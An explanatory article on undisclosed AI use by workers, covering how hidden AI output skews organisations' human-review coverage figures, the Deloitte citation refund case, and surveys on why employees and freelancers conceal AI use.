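# Undisclosed AI use at work: estimating the hidden share and correcting human review figures

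## How undisclosed AI work drops out of review figures

Undisclosed AI use at work means that an employee or freelancer uses AI for a task without telling someone who has an interest in knowing: the employer, the client, or the colleague who checks the result. The practice is common, and in at least one large survey more than half of employees admitted to some form of it. Most discussion of it concerns leaked data and embarrassing errors, but it also distorts figures on human review. Organisations have begun to report how much of their AI output a human reviews, and they can only count the output they know about.

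Review coverage is the share of an organisation's AI-produced work that a human has reviewed. The hard part is measuring the denominator, the total amount of AI-produced work. A firm can count the documents its managers approved last quarter without knowing how any of them were produced, but to calculate what share of its AI documents they approved, it must first identify all its AI documents.

AI-produced work means finished work of which AI made a substantial part. "Substantial" has no natural threshold, so whoever counts has to state the one they used. One firm might count any document with a paragraph pasted from a chatbot, while another might count only documents whose whole first draft came from a chatbot. The two firms would get different coverage figures from the same documents.

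An organisation's AI log is the record it uses to count AI-produced work. It may consist of usage logs from AI tools, staff declarations, document labels, a central register, or a mixture of these. Hidden work is AI-produced work with no entry in the log, whether its author lied about using AI or forgot to tick a box.

- Reported review coverage (c) is the logged AI-produced work that a human reviewed, divided by all logged AI-produced work.
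- True review coverage (C) is all AI-produced work that a human reviewed, divided by all AI-produced work.
- The hidden share (h) is hidden work divided by all AI-produced work, logged and hidden.

An organisation can calculate c from its own records, but not C or h, because the records don't include hidden work. When a company announces that it reviews 90% of its AI output, that figure is c, but most readers will mistake it for C.

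### Who publishes review figures

Governments make some of the boldest claims about review coverage. Australian federal agencies publish statements about how they use AI, and a website called APS AI Tracker follows the changes, using a language model to write the summaries. According to its *Department of Social Services* page, that department has committed to having a human check all AI outputs before anyone acts on them, which amounts to a claim of 100% coverage. The department added the commitment in a revision dated January 2026, when its register of AI use cases was only planned. By July it described the register and related work as "substantially implemented", though the tracker's current summary still lists the register as in development.

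External Reporting Australia, a smaller agency, is further along. According to its APS AI Tracker page, new in December 2026, it already has a use-case register, and staff review each use. But such a register normally lists kinds of use, such as summarising documents, not each summary. It can support a rule that humans check everything without providing a count of what they should have checked. Claims like these are therefore better read as policies than as measurements.

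The consultancy McKinsey has asked companies about review directly. In its report *The state of AI*, published in March 2025, 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said employees review all the content it creates before use. About as many said employees check 20% or less of it; Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives this share as 30%. Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than those in other industries to report full review.

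These numbers come from a July 2024 survey in which McKinsey asked 1,491 people in 101 countries about their own organisations, not from a count of documents. A respondent who answers "all" is presumably thinking of the content she knows to come from AI. McKinsey's examples are a chatbot's reply to a customer and an AI-generated image in marketing material, which usually come from systems that a company set up on purpose. A memo that somebody drafted with AI on a phone comes to mind less easily. The 27% is therefore best understood as the share of respondents who believe that c is 100% where they work, and it is weak evidence about C anywhere.

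The 27% figure is also old, since it reflects what respondents believed in the middle of 2024. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a new round of the survey, with 1,719 respondents in May and June 2026, but gives no updated share of output reviewed. The closest item is about whether an organisation has determined "how and when model outputs need a human in the loop", and an organisation could have such a rule and still review very little.

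### One memo, from prompt to delivery

The example firm is imaginary and has 200 staff. It finishes 10,000 documents in a quarter. Its AI log lists 2,000 of them as AI-produced, and a human reviewed 1,800 of these. The firm reports review coverage of 90%, which is correct for the documents in the log.

An analyst at the firm has to write a two-page client memo about a change in import rules. She opens a chatbot on her personal account, because she is used to it, and enters a prompt and her notes. She cuts a paragraph from the draft it produces, corrects the client's name, pastes the text into the firm's template and saves it to the document system. By almost any threshold, AI wrote a substantial part of this memo.

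The example firm logs AI use in two ways. Its licensed AI assistant records every session, and its document system has a box for authors to tick if they used AI. The assistant has no record of the memo because she typed the prompt somewhere else. The memo drops out when she saves the file without ticking the box. The firm then counts it among the 8,000 documents that, judging by the log, people wrote by themselves.

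Her manager then opens the memo, queries one sentence, and approves it. The client has it by the afternoon. This is ordinary review, a check by someone who hasn't been told that AI made the work. The check may have been a good one. But when the firm's compliance officer prepares the quarterly figure, she starts from the 2,000 logged documents and looks up whether each has an approval. The memo is not on her list, so she never looks up its approval, and the figure omits this reviewed piece of AI work from both its numerator and its denominator.

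In a firm where managers approve most documents, a lot of hidden AI work will have had ordinary review, so the work missing from the log did not all go out unchecked. It is harder to say how effective that review is. A manager who believes that a colleague wrote a memo reads it for judgement and tone, and probably doesn't check that every source exists, because colleagues seldom make sources up. Jack Castonguay, who teaches accounting at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that accounting firms should review AI output "as if it were prepared by an intern or new hire". A manager can only decide to do that if she knows that AI produced the work. So anyone who states a value for C also has to state whether ordinary review counts towards it.

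One memo makes no difference to the firm's figure. A thousand hidden documents in the quarter would change what that 90% means.

### Undisclosed, unsanctioned, unlogged, unreviewed

"Shadow AI" properly refers only to unsanctioned AI use, meaning the use of AI tools that the organisation has not approved, whether or not the worker admits to it. The analyst's memo was reviewed, but it was undisclosed and unlogged. It was also unsanctioned if the firm forbids personal accounts.

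AI work is "undisclosed" if the worker hasn't told a particular party about it, so the term is incomplete without naming that party. The work is "unsanctioned" if the organisation's rules don't permit the tool used, "unlogged" if the relevant record has no entry for it, and "unreviewed" if no human checked it. Any of the four can be true without the others.

| Case | Disclosed? | Sanctioned? | Logged? | Reviewed? |
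| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved tool, used silently | No | Yes | Depends on how the firm logs | Perhaps, by someone who does not know |
| Banned tool, admitted to the manager | To the manager | No | Only if someone records the admission | Perhaps, by someone who knows |
| Employer knows, client does not | To the employer only | By the employer | Perhaps in the employer's log, not in the client's | Perhaps |
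| Mentioned aloud, never recorded | To whoever was listening | Either | No | Perhaps, by someone who knows |

A firm's logging method matters most when a worker uses an approved tool without disclosing it. If the firm logs only what workers declare, the work is hidden. If it logs from the tool's own records, there is at least a trace of the session, although somebody still has to connect that session to a document. The same behaviour can therefore count as hidden work in one firm and logged work in another.

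Work done with a banned AI tool may be missing from review figures even when the worker tells her manager about it. If the declaration form lists only approved tools, it has no place to record the banned one, although the manager may have checked the result with unusual care.

People tend to misclassify AI use that is disclosed only aloud. An analyst might tell a meeting that she had the assistant draft the first version, and her manager might later check the references one by one. This is the best kind of review, because the manager knew about the AI use, but the document is still hidden work because nobody recorded that use. A survey that asks workers whether they conceal their AI use will count silent users whose sessions the firm logged automatically and miss open users whose work never reached the log. The concealment rate is therefore related to h but can't substitute for it, even before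 accounting for how many documents each worker produces.

### Deloitte's report for an Australian department

Deloitte Australia lost part of a fee in 2025 because of a gap between what it knew, as the employer, and what its client knew. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system used to penalise job seekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte proposed using generative AI, and the department agreed to one use, helping to analyse computer code with a ChatGPT-based set of tools running on the department's own cloud service. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025.

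In a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte explained that just before delivery its team had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI platform, for what it called publishing tasks. The team had used them to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Some of the resulting citations were to works that do not exist. Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, had alerted the media. On 22 August a journalist sent the client department a list of false references, and the department asked Deloitte to respond by the end of that day.

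Deloitte and its client disagree about what Deloitte disclosed next. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte said it had advised the client of "the nature and cause of the errors". Tania Rishniw, the client's deputy secretary, contradicted this on 8 September, in correspondence that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has since released. She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised at once for poorly transcribed citations but had never told the department that AI was the cause. She also wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and she asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back. A department spokesperson later confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had paid a refund. If Rishniw is right, the client apparently learned the cause from Deloitte's letter to the Department of Finance, two months after the date on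 the report.

The case does not fit the four properties neatly. Deloitte did not tell the client it had used AI for the citations. This was not clearly shadow AI, because MyAssist is Deloitte's own platform, but the client had consented only to code analysis. If the department had kept an AI log, it might well have included the report because of the code analysis. A reviewer following that entry would have checked the wrong part of the document.

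Deloitte's letters differ on whether the work was reviewed. In September the firm wrote that staff had reviewed AI output before using it, and that this review "corrected some errors" but missed others. In October Deloitte (2025) conceded, in an apology signed by its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". These statements can both be true if somebody looked at the citations but not in the way the firm's rules required. But a coverage figure must count the work as either reviewed or not reviewed, and Deloitte's letters, sent within six weeks of each other, support both classifications.

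The case also shows a problem with thresholds based on how much of a document AI wrote. The report ran to 237 pages, and the publishing tasks done with AI affected the references and the summary of one court case. The errors that led to the refund request were in that small part. A rule that counts a document as AI-produced when, say, a third of its text came from AI would very likely have left this report out.

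The correction left the record incomplete. On 26 September Deloitte sent the department a list of its changes, including a new passage in the methodology recording the AI use that the department had agreed to. The list has no matching entry for the citations or the case summary. The department published the revised report on 3 October and replaced it again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page. In the meantime, officials had begun asking other departments that contract with Deloitte whether they had concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). A client that discovers one undisclosed use cannot easily count the others, because its own records depend on what its suppliers chose to tell it.

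Telling the client about the AI use would not have corrected the references. Deloitte later wrote a A$166,000 study for the government of Western Australia on merging three universities, and declared in it that generative AI had helped to gather research, summarise information and proofread. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, reports that the study still cited sources that do not exist and, in an appendix, gave a total of A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million. Because the study declared its AI use, a client could have recorded it in an AI log. If someone had then only read it through and marked it as reviewed, it would have raised reported coverage by as much as a study whose every reference had been checked.

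## What surveys of concealed AI use have found

The best-known figure on concealed AI use comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which reported that 57% of employees had used AI at work in non-transparent ways, such as presenting AI-generated content as their own. The study does not support reading this figure as the share of workers who hide their AI use, or multiplying it by a headcount to estimate how many do.

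### The Melbourne and KPMG study

Researchers at the University of Melbourne ran the study with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, they surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, a little over 1,000 in each. The respondents came from commercial research panels, and in most countries they matched the adult population on age, gender and region. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the university funded the study. According to the report, the university team conducted it independently, but KPMG sells advice on governing AI and so has an interest in the subject.

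Only the 32,352 respondents who had a job answered the questions about AI at work. Of these, 16% were self-employed and another 7% owned a business with staff, although the report calls them all employees. A freelancer can hide AI use only from clients, not from an employer. Each country contributed a similar number of people, so the pooled figures give Estonia about as much weight as India and don't estimate a share of the world's workers.

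Two of the items concern concealment. Respondents saw "At your work, how often have you…" above a list of behaviours and chose an answer for each, from "never" to "very often".

| Behaviour | Never | Rarely | Sometimes, often or very often | Ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" | 39% | 19% | 42% | 61% |
| "Presented AI-generated content as your own" | 45% | 16% | 39% | 55% |

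The researchers' own article in Fast Company Middle East gives the same 61% and 55%.

The 57% figure seems to be some kind of average of two results: 61% of respondents had avoided revealing their AI use, and 55% had presented AI content as their own. It can't be the share who did at least one of these things, which would be at least 61%, or the share who did both, which would be at most 55%. The mean of 61 and 55 is 58, though rounding or the scoring method could account for the difference. The report doesn't explain the calculation, but its overall result for all eleven behaviours on the list equals the mean of the eleven. If the 57% is also a mean, it is an index of non-transparency rather than a share of people.

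The published figures imply that at least 61% of respondents avoided mentioning their AI use, presented AI drafts as their own, or did both. Between 16% and 55% did both. The two groups probably overlap a good deal, since a person who presents an AI draft as her own will usually also avoid mentioning the AI.

Summaries of the study have blurred this. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, over half of employees have avoided revealing their AI use "and have presented AI-generated content as their own". That is true of each behaviour separately, but it reads as if over half did both. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Are your employees lying to you?* attributes both behaviours to "over half of those surveyed", which would include pensioners and students.

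The percentages cover only employees who use AI. Gillespie and colleagues present their findings on misuse this way, as does the researchers' article in Startup Daily. In the same study, 27% of employees said they never intentionally use AI at work. If the remaining 73% are the base, the 61% who ever avoided revealing AI use come to about 45% of all employees, and the 42% who did so at least sometimes come to about 31%. A firm that applied the 57% to its whole payroll would be counting people who don't intentionally use AI at work.

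For most purposes the 42% is more useful than the 61%. The 61% includes everyone who answered "rarely", some of whom may have concealed using AI for only one email two years earlier. "Sometimes" has no fixed meaning either, but it suggests a habit.

The wording could also make the figures too low, because "avoided revealing" implies intent. A worker who drafts every memo with a chatbot but has never thought to mention it can truthfully answer "never", even though her firm's AI log may include none of those memos. The item also doesn't specify whom the worker avoided telling, so a yes could refer to a manager, a client or a colleague.

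Gillespie and colleagues warn that their findings may understate the problem. Although the questionnaire was anonymous, they expected some social desirability bias, the tendency to give survey answers that make the respondent look good. This warning applies to every survey of this kind. Nobody can tell from the answers alone how large the bias is, but some ways of asking sensitive questions reduce it.

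### What the study found about bans

The study also covers breaches of company rules, such as uploading customer or sales data to a public AI tool. Among workers who said their employer had banned generative AI, 67% reported such breaches. The share was 56% among those who said a policy guided its use, 38% among those who didn't know whether there was a policy, and 33% among those who said there was none.

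These figures measure breaches of the rules, so they don't show that bans make workers hide AI. A worker can break the rules openly, by pasting a customer list into ChatGPT while her manager watches, or follow every rule on data and still tell nobody that a chatbot wrote her report. The report doesn't break down its two concealment items by type of policy.

Even as evidence about breaches, the 67% is weaker than it looks, because it is a share of AI users only. Where an employer has banned generative AI, many of the workers who obey the ban don't use AI at all, so the users who remain are mostly people who had already ignored one rule. Some workers certainly do obey, since 14% of those who never use AI at work said one reason was that it wasn't approved or allowed. The comparison is also partly circular, because one of the listed breaches is using AI in ways that contravene policies, which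 is hard to do where there is no policy. The items about uploading don't have this problem.

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans on AI use "may be ineffective", though only 6% of employees reported a ban. They also caution that data from a single point in time can't establish causes.

### The surveys since

Before the Melbourne study, the figure people cited came from Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 Work Trend Index, in which 52% of people who used AI at work said they were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. That figure measures reluctance and is now mainly of historical interest. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) cites a newer Microsoft figure of 71%, which is easy to confuse with the 52% but concerns unauthorised AI use.

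The strongest survey from 2026 is Deloitte's, of 25,000 workers in the United Kingdom. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that 63% had used generative AI for work and that 31% were using it without their employer's knowledge. The 31% is a share of generative AI users, according to TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’*. In an earlier British poll by Ipsos for the Guardian, 33% of workers said they didn't discuss their AI use with their bosses (Booth, 2025, *Third of workers coy about revealing their use of AI, says survey*).

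WalkMe, an SAP-owned company that sells software for guiding staff through other software, has surveyed American workers about AI every year since 2024. WalkMe's *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026) reports that 32.5% of respondents have passed off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% in 2025. The 2025 survey covered 1,000 people, according to SAP's *New WalkMe survey shadow AI rampant training gaps undermine ROI* (2025), and the 2026 survey covered about twice as many.

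The remaining surveys are smaller or come with less detail about their methods. Slingshot, a maker of workplace software, found that 45% of employees keep their AI use quiet, according to BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work*. Gusto, a payroll company, also found 45%, but for a different behaviour, according to Tech.co's *Gen Z Most Likely to Sneakily Use AI Without Telling the Boss*. HRreview's *Most workers ‘hide their AI use as training gap widens’* reports a figure of 81% from Cornerstone, which sells training software. Use.AI, which sells access to several AI models through one interface, found 46%. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* notes that the company disclosed neither its sampling method nor a margin of error.

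| Survey | Date | Sample | Sponsor | What respondents reported | Base | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | 32,352 workers, 47 countries | KPMG, University of Melbourne | Ever avoided revealing AI use | Workers who use AI | 61% |
| WalkMe, described by SAP | July 2025 | 1,000 US adults | WalkMe | Have passed off AI work as their own | Workers who use AI | 48.7% |
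| WalkMe | June 2026 | 2,037 US adults | WalkMe | Have passed off AI work as their own | Workers who use AI | 32.5% |
| Ipsos, reported by Booth | Published Sept 2025 | Over 1,500 British workers | The Guardian | Do not discuss their AI use with bosses | Workers | 33% |
| Slingshot, reported by BetaNews | No date given | 500 US adults | Slingshot | Keep AI use quiet | Employees | 45% |
| Gusto, reported by Tech.co | No date given | 1,000 US employees | Gusto | Used AI without asking or telling their manager | Employees | 45% |
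| Cornerstone, reported by HRreview | No date given | 2,000 UK employees | Cornerstone | Do not always disclose AI use | Weekly AI users | 81% |
| Use.AI, reported by The Next Web | Published July 2026 | 7,200 adults in the US, Europe, UK and Latin America | Use.AI | Would not reveal AI's role in work under their own name | Adults | 46% |
| Deloitte, reported by Woollacott | Published Sept 2026 | 25,000 UK workers | Deloitte | Use generative AI without their employer's knowledge | Generative AI users | 31% |

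### Why the figures range from 31% to 81%

Much of the spread comes from how often a worker must fail to disclose AI use to be counted. Cornerstone's 81% covers everyone who does "not always" disclose, so a worker who mentions AI nine times out of ten is counted with one who never does. In the Melbourne study, the share who avoided revealing AI use drops by 19 points when workers who answered "rarely" are not counted as avoiding it.

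Gusto's survey shows how wording affects the results among the same respondents. While 45% had used AI without going through their manager, only 19% said they don't mention AI at all when they discuss their work. Another 24% say AI helped but don't give details, and a further 24% say it depends on the circumstances. The survey could therefore support a concealment rate of 19%, or about 67% if it includes people who are vague or selective.

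The 45% figure is hard to interpret because Tech.co describes what it measures in three ways: using AI without consulting the manager first, without seeking permission, and without telling the manager. Only the third is undisclosed use. An employee who tries a chatbot on Monday and tells her manager on Tuesday fits the first two descriptions but not the third.

The Use.AI survey asked adults in general what they would do, rather than what they had done, and some of them may never have used AI for work. It is also unclear how much AI involvement the answers covered. According to The Next Web, respondents wouldn't reveal that AI "played a role" in their work, whereas TechRadar's *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* refers to work that AI mostly produced. The difference matters because many people who wouldn't mention a spelling check would still disclose that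 a chatbot wrote a report.

Workers also have innocent reasons for not mentioning AI. In Slingshot's survey, many older workers who didn't mention it saw no need to, while workers aged 18 to 28 were more likely to worry about being judged. The 45% figure includes both groups. That would be a serious flaw in a study of workplace stigma, but it matters less for an AI log, because an undeclared document is missing from the log whatever the author's reason. Gen Z's 48% is hardly different from the overall 45%, although BetaNews put Gen Z in its headline. With 500 respondents spread over four age groups, a three-point gap is not meaningful.

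Deloitte's wording is better because it specifies that the employer is the one who doesn't know, but the answers still reflect only what workers believe their employer knows. An employee may think nobody knows about her sessions with a licensed assistant when the firm's software records each one.

The group a percentage is based on matters almost as much as the question's wording. Deloitte's 31% is a share of generative AI users. Because 63% of workers had used the technology, that comes to about 20% of all workers. The comparable Melbourne figure for having ever avoided revealing AI use is about 45%. This large gap could come from the word "ever", from comparing one country with 47, or from the year and a half or more between the surveys.

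The Ipsos poll shows that keeping quiet about AI use can look rarer when the percentage is taken from all workers instead of only those who use AI. A third of the workers said they didn't discuss their use with bosses, which looks low next to 81%. But Booth also reports that only 13% of UK adults openly discuss AI use with senior staff. If the two percentages described the same people, more than twice as many would keep quiet as would speak openly, and the rest would either not use AI or fall somewhere in between.

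Surveys disagree widely on how many workers use banned AI tools. Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reported in June that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using them. Three months later, as Claims Journal reports, Deloitte found that almost one in ten UK workers had used a tool that their employer has banned or would disapprove of. Limiting Deloitte's figure to people who have used AI at work would raise it to about 16% at most, so the rest of the gap must come from the wording or the choice of respondents. With a gap this large, averaging the two results would be unwise.

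Most of the sponsors sell AI, or training and advice on managing it. A sponsor chooses the questions and decides which answer goes in the headline, though I see little reason to suspect these sponsors of inventing answers.

 

WalkMe's press releases emphasized different problems in 2025 and 2026, and its software would be a plausible remedy for either. In the 2025 release, which SAP published, WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, described "a full-blown governance crisis" over unapproved tools. The 2026 headline was about overconfidence, and the fall in the number of workers who admitted to passing off AI work as their own appeared further down.

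### Whether concealment is falling

WalkMe's series is the only one of these surveys that shows a trend, a drop from 48.7% to 32.5%. That 16-point drop is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the difference would be about four points with random samples of these sizes. But online panels aren't random samples, so a change in who joined the panel could account for some of the drop.

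WalkMe's explanation is that workers "are becoming more comfortable" with AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*, is more sceptical, arguing that workers no longer need to fake competence because they sincerely believe they have it. That would explain why the share who had pretended to know AI in a meeting fell from 45.2% to 28.3% in the same survey. It doesn't explain why fewer people would pass off AI work as their own, since a confident user can do that as easily as a nervous one.

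The two admissions are quite different, yet they fell by almost the same amount, 17 and 16 points. Respondents might have become more comfortable, or more guarded about admitting anything, or the panel might have included different people.

WalkMe also sets no time limit when it reports the share of workers who "have passed off" AI work. Taken literally, people becoming more open can't lower that share, because someone who passed off a report in 2025 still counts in 2026. The share can fall if new AI users who have never done this join the pool, and the pool has grown. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports Gallup's finding that the share of employed Americans who use AI in their job at least a few times a year rose from 46% to 50% in a single quarter, up to February 2026.

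But newcomers alone probably can't account for the fall. Even if none of them had ever passed off AI work, the pool would have had to grow by half in a year to bring 48.7% down to 32.5%. At the quarterly rate Gallup measured, it would grow by only about 40%. So some of the fall most likely comes from people answering differently. They may have taken the question to be about recent months, in which case their answers could reflect a real change in behaviour.

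There is some evidence that people have become more open about using AI. *UK workers wary of AI despite Starmer's push to increase uptake* reports that Keiichi Nakata, a professor at Henley Business School, said people were more comfortable being transparent about AI than they had been 12 months earlier, though some stigma remained. In Ireland, the share of respondents whose company encourages generative AI rose from 24% in 2024 to 46%, according to *Nearly two thirds (65%) of employees use free external GenAI in work*, an IFSC.ie article on a Deloitte survey of 1,000 people. When a manager has told everyone to use AI, employees may no longer feel that handing in an AI draft is passing it off as their own work, whether or not anybody mentions the AI.

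The meaning of "own work" may have changed too. In Use.AI's survey, 69% said that AI output belongs to them if they gave the instructions and approved the final version, and 74% said so if they had revised it. A worker who holds this view can honestly answer no to WalkMe's question even if another worker would answer yes for doing the same thing. Use.AI has published only one round of these questions, so its data can't establish whether the view is spreading. If it is, the effect on AI logs would be the opposite of what WalkMe's trend suggests. Workers who regard an AI draft as their own have little reason to tick a box saying that AI produced it, so hidden work could increase while fewer people admit to hiding anything.

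WalkMe's results therefore show that fewer American AI users admit to passing off AI work as their own, though the number who do it may not have fallen. The two British results, 33% in 2025 and 31% in 2026, don't settle the question or establish a flat trend, because Ipsos and Deloitte asked different questions of different groups.

### People and pieces of work

All of these surveys count people. To calculate its hidden share, a firm would need to know how many pieces of work those people produced with AI and did not declare, and none of the surveys measures this.

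The frequency answers in the Melbourne study don't show what share of work involves undisclosed AI use, because "sometimes" describes how often a person avoided revealing AI use, and the number of documents affected also depends on how much that person uses AI. In that study, 17% of employees used AI daily, while 30% used it only every few months or a few times a year. A daily user who sometimes conceals AI use could easily leave more work undeclared than an occasional user who always conceals it.

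If the example firm's 200 staff resembled the Melbourne respondents, about 146 of them would use AI at work and about 89 would at some point have avoided revealing it. Those 89 could include someone who kept quiet about using AI for a single email last year and someone who wrote 50 of this quarter's documents with a chatbot on her phone, and the survey results would count each of them as one yes.

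## Why workers do not tell employers or clients

Workers don't disclose AI use for several reasons. Some regard it as ordinary software and see nothing to report. Others are unsure of the rules, know they are breaking one, or expect a manager or client to think less of them. The reason affects where undisclosed use is most common and whether asking would reveal it. A worker who never thought to mention AI will probably say so if asked, but one who ignored a ban has good reason not to.

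### Freelancers and their clients

The most detailed study of disclosure concerns freelancers, who have no employer's rules to follow and must work out with each client what to disclose. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers and then surveyed 100. They also asked 145 clients matching questions and collected the clients' AI policies. Another 100 freelancers then read some of those policies and said what they thought each one allowed and required.

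The 41 interviewees described five practices:

| When the freelancer discloses AI use | Interviewees |
| --- | --- |
| Only if the client asks | 16 (39%) |
| With reassurance that AI only supported the work | 9 (22%) |
| Depending on the project | 8 (20%) |
| Openly, without being asked | 5 (12%) |
| Never | 3 (7%) |

Only three people ruled out disclosure. The 16 who waited to be asked would usually answer in general terms, such as saying they had used AI "as a helper", which doesn't show whether AI produced a substantial part of the work. Many clients never ask, or ask only once they suspect something.

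In the surveys, 25.9% of clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use proactively, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would. Clients disagreed among themselves, and 40.7% thought disclosure unnecessary, compared with 53.8% of freelancers. The overall difference in attitude between the two groups was moderate, at 0.41 standard deviations (Cohen's d, on which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large).

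Many freelancers assume that their clients already know. In the same study, 63.5% of freelancers thought clients could recognise AI use most of the time just by looking at the work. Clients rated their own confidence at 3.11 on a five-point scale, barely above the midpoint, and the platforms gave them no detection tools. One freelancer took a client's silence as approval, though the client may not have noticed.

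Freelancers also inferred permission to use AI from the job itself, taking a large volume of work, a short deadline and low pay as signs that the client must expect it. One gave the example of 500 spreadsheet tasks due the following Wednesday. A job like that could add 500 items to the undeclared work, and an estimate that samples only important documents would miss them all.

Clients would have allowed much of this undisclosed use. About 78% of clients said they would permit AI, while about 66% of freelancers believed they had permission, although that difference could be due to chance. A search for banned tools would therefore find only part of the undisclosed use.

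### Too ordinary to mention

Some employees don't mention using AI because it seems too ordinary to bring up or because their colleagues aren't interested. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who used generative AI at work every week. They excluded anyone whose employer explicitly banned it, so bans can't explain why these people kept quiet. A professor of digital business said she didn't talk about AI for the same reason she didn't talk about Google or Excel. A software engineer compared it to typing, which nobody discusses key by key. A data analyst would happily have explained her methods, but her colleagues only wanted the answer.

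Researchers seem to think similarly. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a survey of 777 researchers in which the likely reasons for not disclosing AI use included that they judged their own use appropriate and felt that everyone now uses AI.

Work that goes undeclared for this reason is probably routine, and authors may often produce it with approved tools that record the session. They should also be the easiest to survey, as long as the question is about a particular document and doesn't include words like "hide".

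But telling an interviewer "it's just a tool" is also more comfortable than admitting embarrassment, so some people who say it may be embarrassed too.

Xia and colleagues found that people remove the signs of AI from their work for two reasons. Some do it to avoid stigma. A trainee solicitor didn't tell older colleagues about AI because she thought they looked down on it. Others do it because they consider AI drafts mediocre, and fixing them confirms their own expertise. A lecturer used a list of words that give away students' AI use, such as "delves", to clean up his own writing. Either way, editing removes the traces that somebody might later look for, so the most skilful users' work is likely to be the hardest to recognise as AI-assisted.

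One interviewee used AI to fix a colleague's Excel formula, and she thought he was a genius. He didn't correct her, because he liked being the person people came to for help.

### Unclear rules and bans

Even workers who would follow their employer's rules on AI may not disclose that they use it while those rules are unsettled. A cybersecurity engineer told Xia and colleagues that she wouldn't want to admit to daily AI use while her employer's policies were still in draft. She believed that everyone used AI in some way and that nobody said so.

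*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in a software organisation, gives some idea of how common this uncertainty can be. Of 65 staff who answered a standard form, 41 knew of no AI policy and 18 knew of one but were unclear about the details. The other six said they knew the policy and followed it. The 36 staff who reported using AI most often were hardly better informed, with 31 unaware of a policy or unclear about its details. The study doesn't establish whether the organisation had a policy that staff could have known about.

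A written policy doesn't necessarily make clear what AI use is allowed. Many of the policies that Hwang and colleagues collected told freelancers to use "common sense" or to avoid AI on "sensitive topics" without saying which topics those were. Some policies headed "no AI" still allowed it for drafting or administration. Freelancers tended to think that strict policies allowed more AI use than the client intended and that generous ones allowed less.

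Freelancers and clients also disagreed about which uses are minor. Freelancers consistently considered writing emails minor, whereas clients considered an email to a customer a major task. A freelancer could therefore honestly leave out uses that the client would have counted.

A ban on AI gives workers a stronger reason to keep quiet about using it. Clients who prohibited AI still expected freelancers to tell them about a breach, but freelancers often reasoned that telling would only confirm their misconduct. Freelancers said they would be more willing to disclose AI use under policies that encouraged it, but they were answering about hypothetical jobs. Some of the low willingness under bans may also reflect obedience, since a freelancer who means to obey a ban has nothing to disclose.

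In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight worked for companies that prohibited generative AI, and five of those eight admitted to using it secretly.

These workers had unusually strong reasons to use AI. One said that finding an error in a thousand lines of code with a screen reader could take a whole day. He used ChatGPT to find missing parentheses on line 998. AI also let some of them avoid revealing their disability to clients, and one had lost contracts after revealing it. Explaining why they needed AI could also reveal the disability. Five people out of eight is not enough to estimate a rate for workers in general, but the cases show how a ban can fail even when employees understand it.

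Three participants used AI on personal laptops to protect themselves, which would leave no record on a company device. One person who sometimes supervised other employees had noticed such use and deliberately ignored it. Another participant, whose company didn't ban AI, kept their description of their use to the organisation general because they feared that details would lead to restrictions. That work might appear in an AI log, but the entry would be too vague for a reviewer to know what to check.

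The Melbourne study did not establish whether bans cause concealment, but the interviews make it plausible that they do for some people. The interviews also suggest that estimates of hidden use will be least reliable at firms that have banned AI, because workers who use it there have reason both to avoid the firm's systems and to lie in a survey.

### What disclosure costs a worker

Workers who fear being judged for using AI are right that some people will judge them. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, each described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025). In the first, 497 people imagined using either AI or a conventional tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to see them as lazier and less competent, and said they would be less likely to disclose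 it. In the second, 1,215 people read about an employee who had help from AI, help from a colleague, or no help. They rated the AI user as lazier and less competent than either of the others, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation.

Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of Python code. They rated its author's competence at 6.18 on an 11-point scale when told that the author had used AI, and at 6.80 otherwise, a drop of 0.31 standard deviations, or about 9%. The drop was 0.83 points for women and 0.41 for men. Ratings of the code itself hardly changed.

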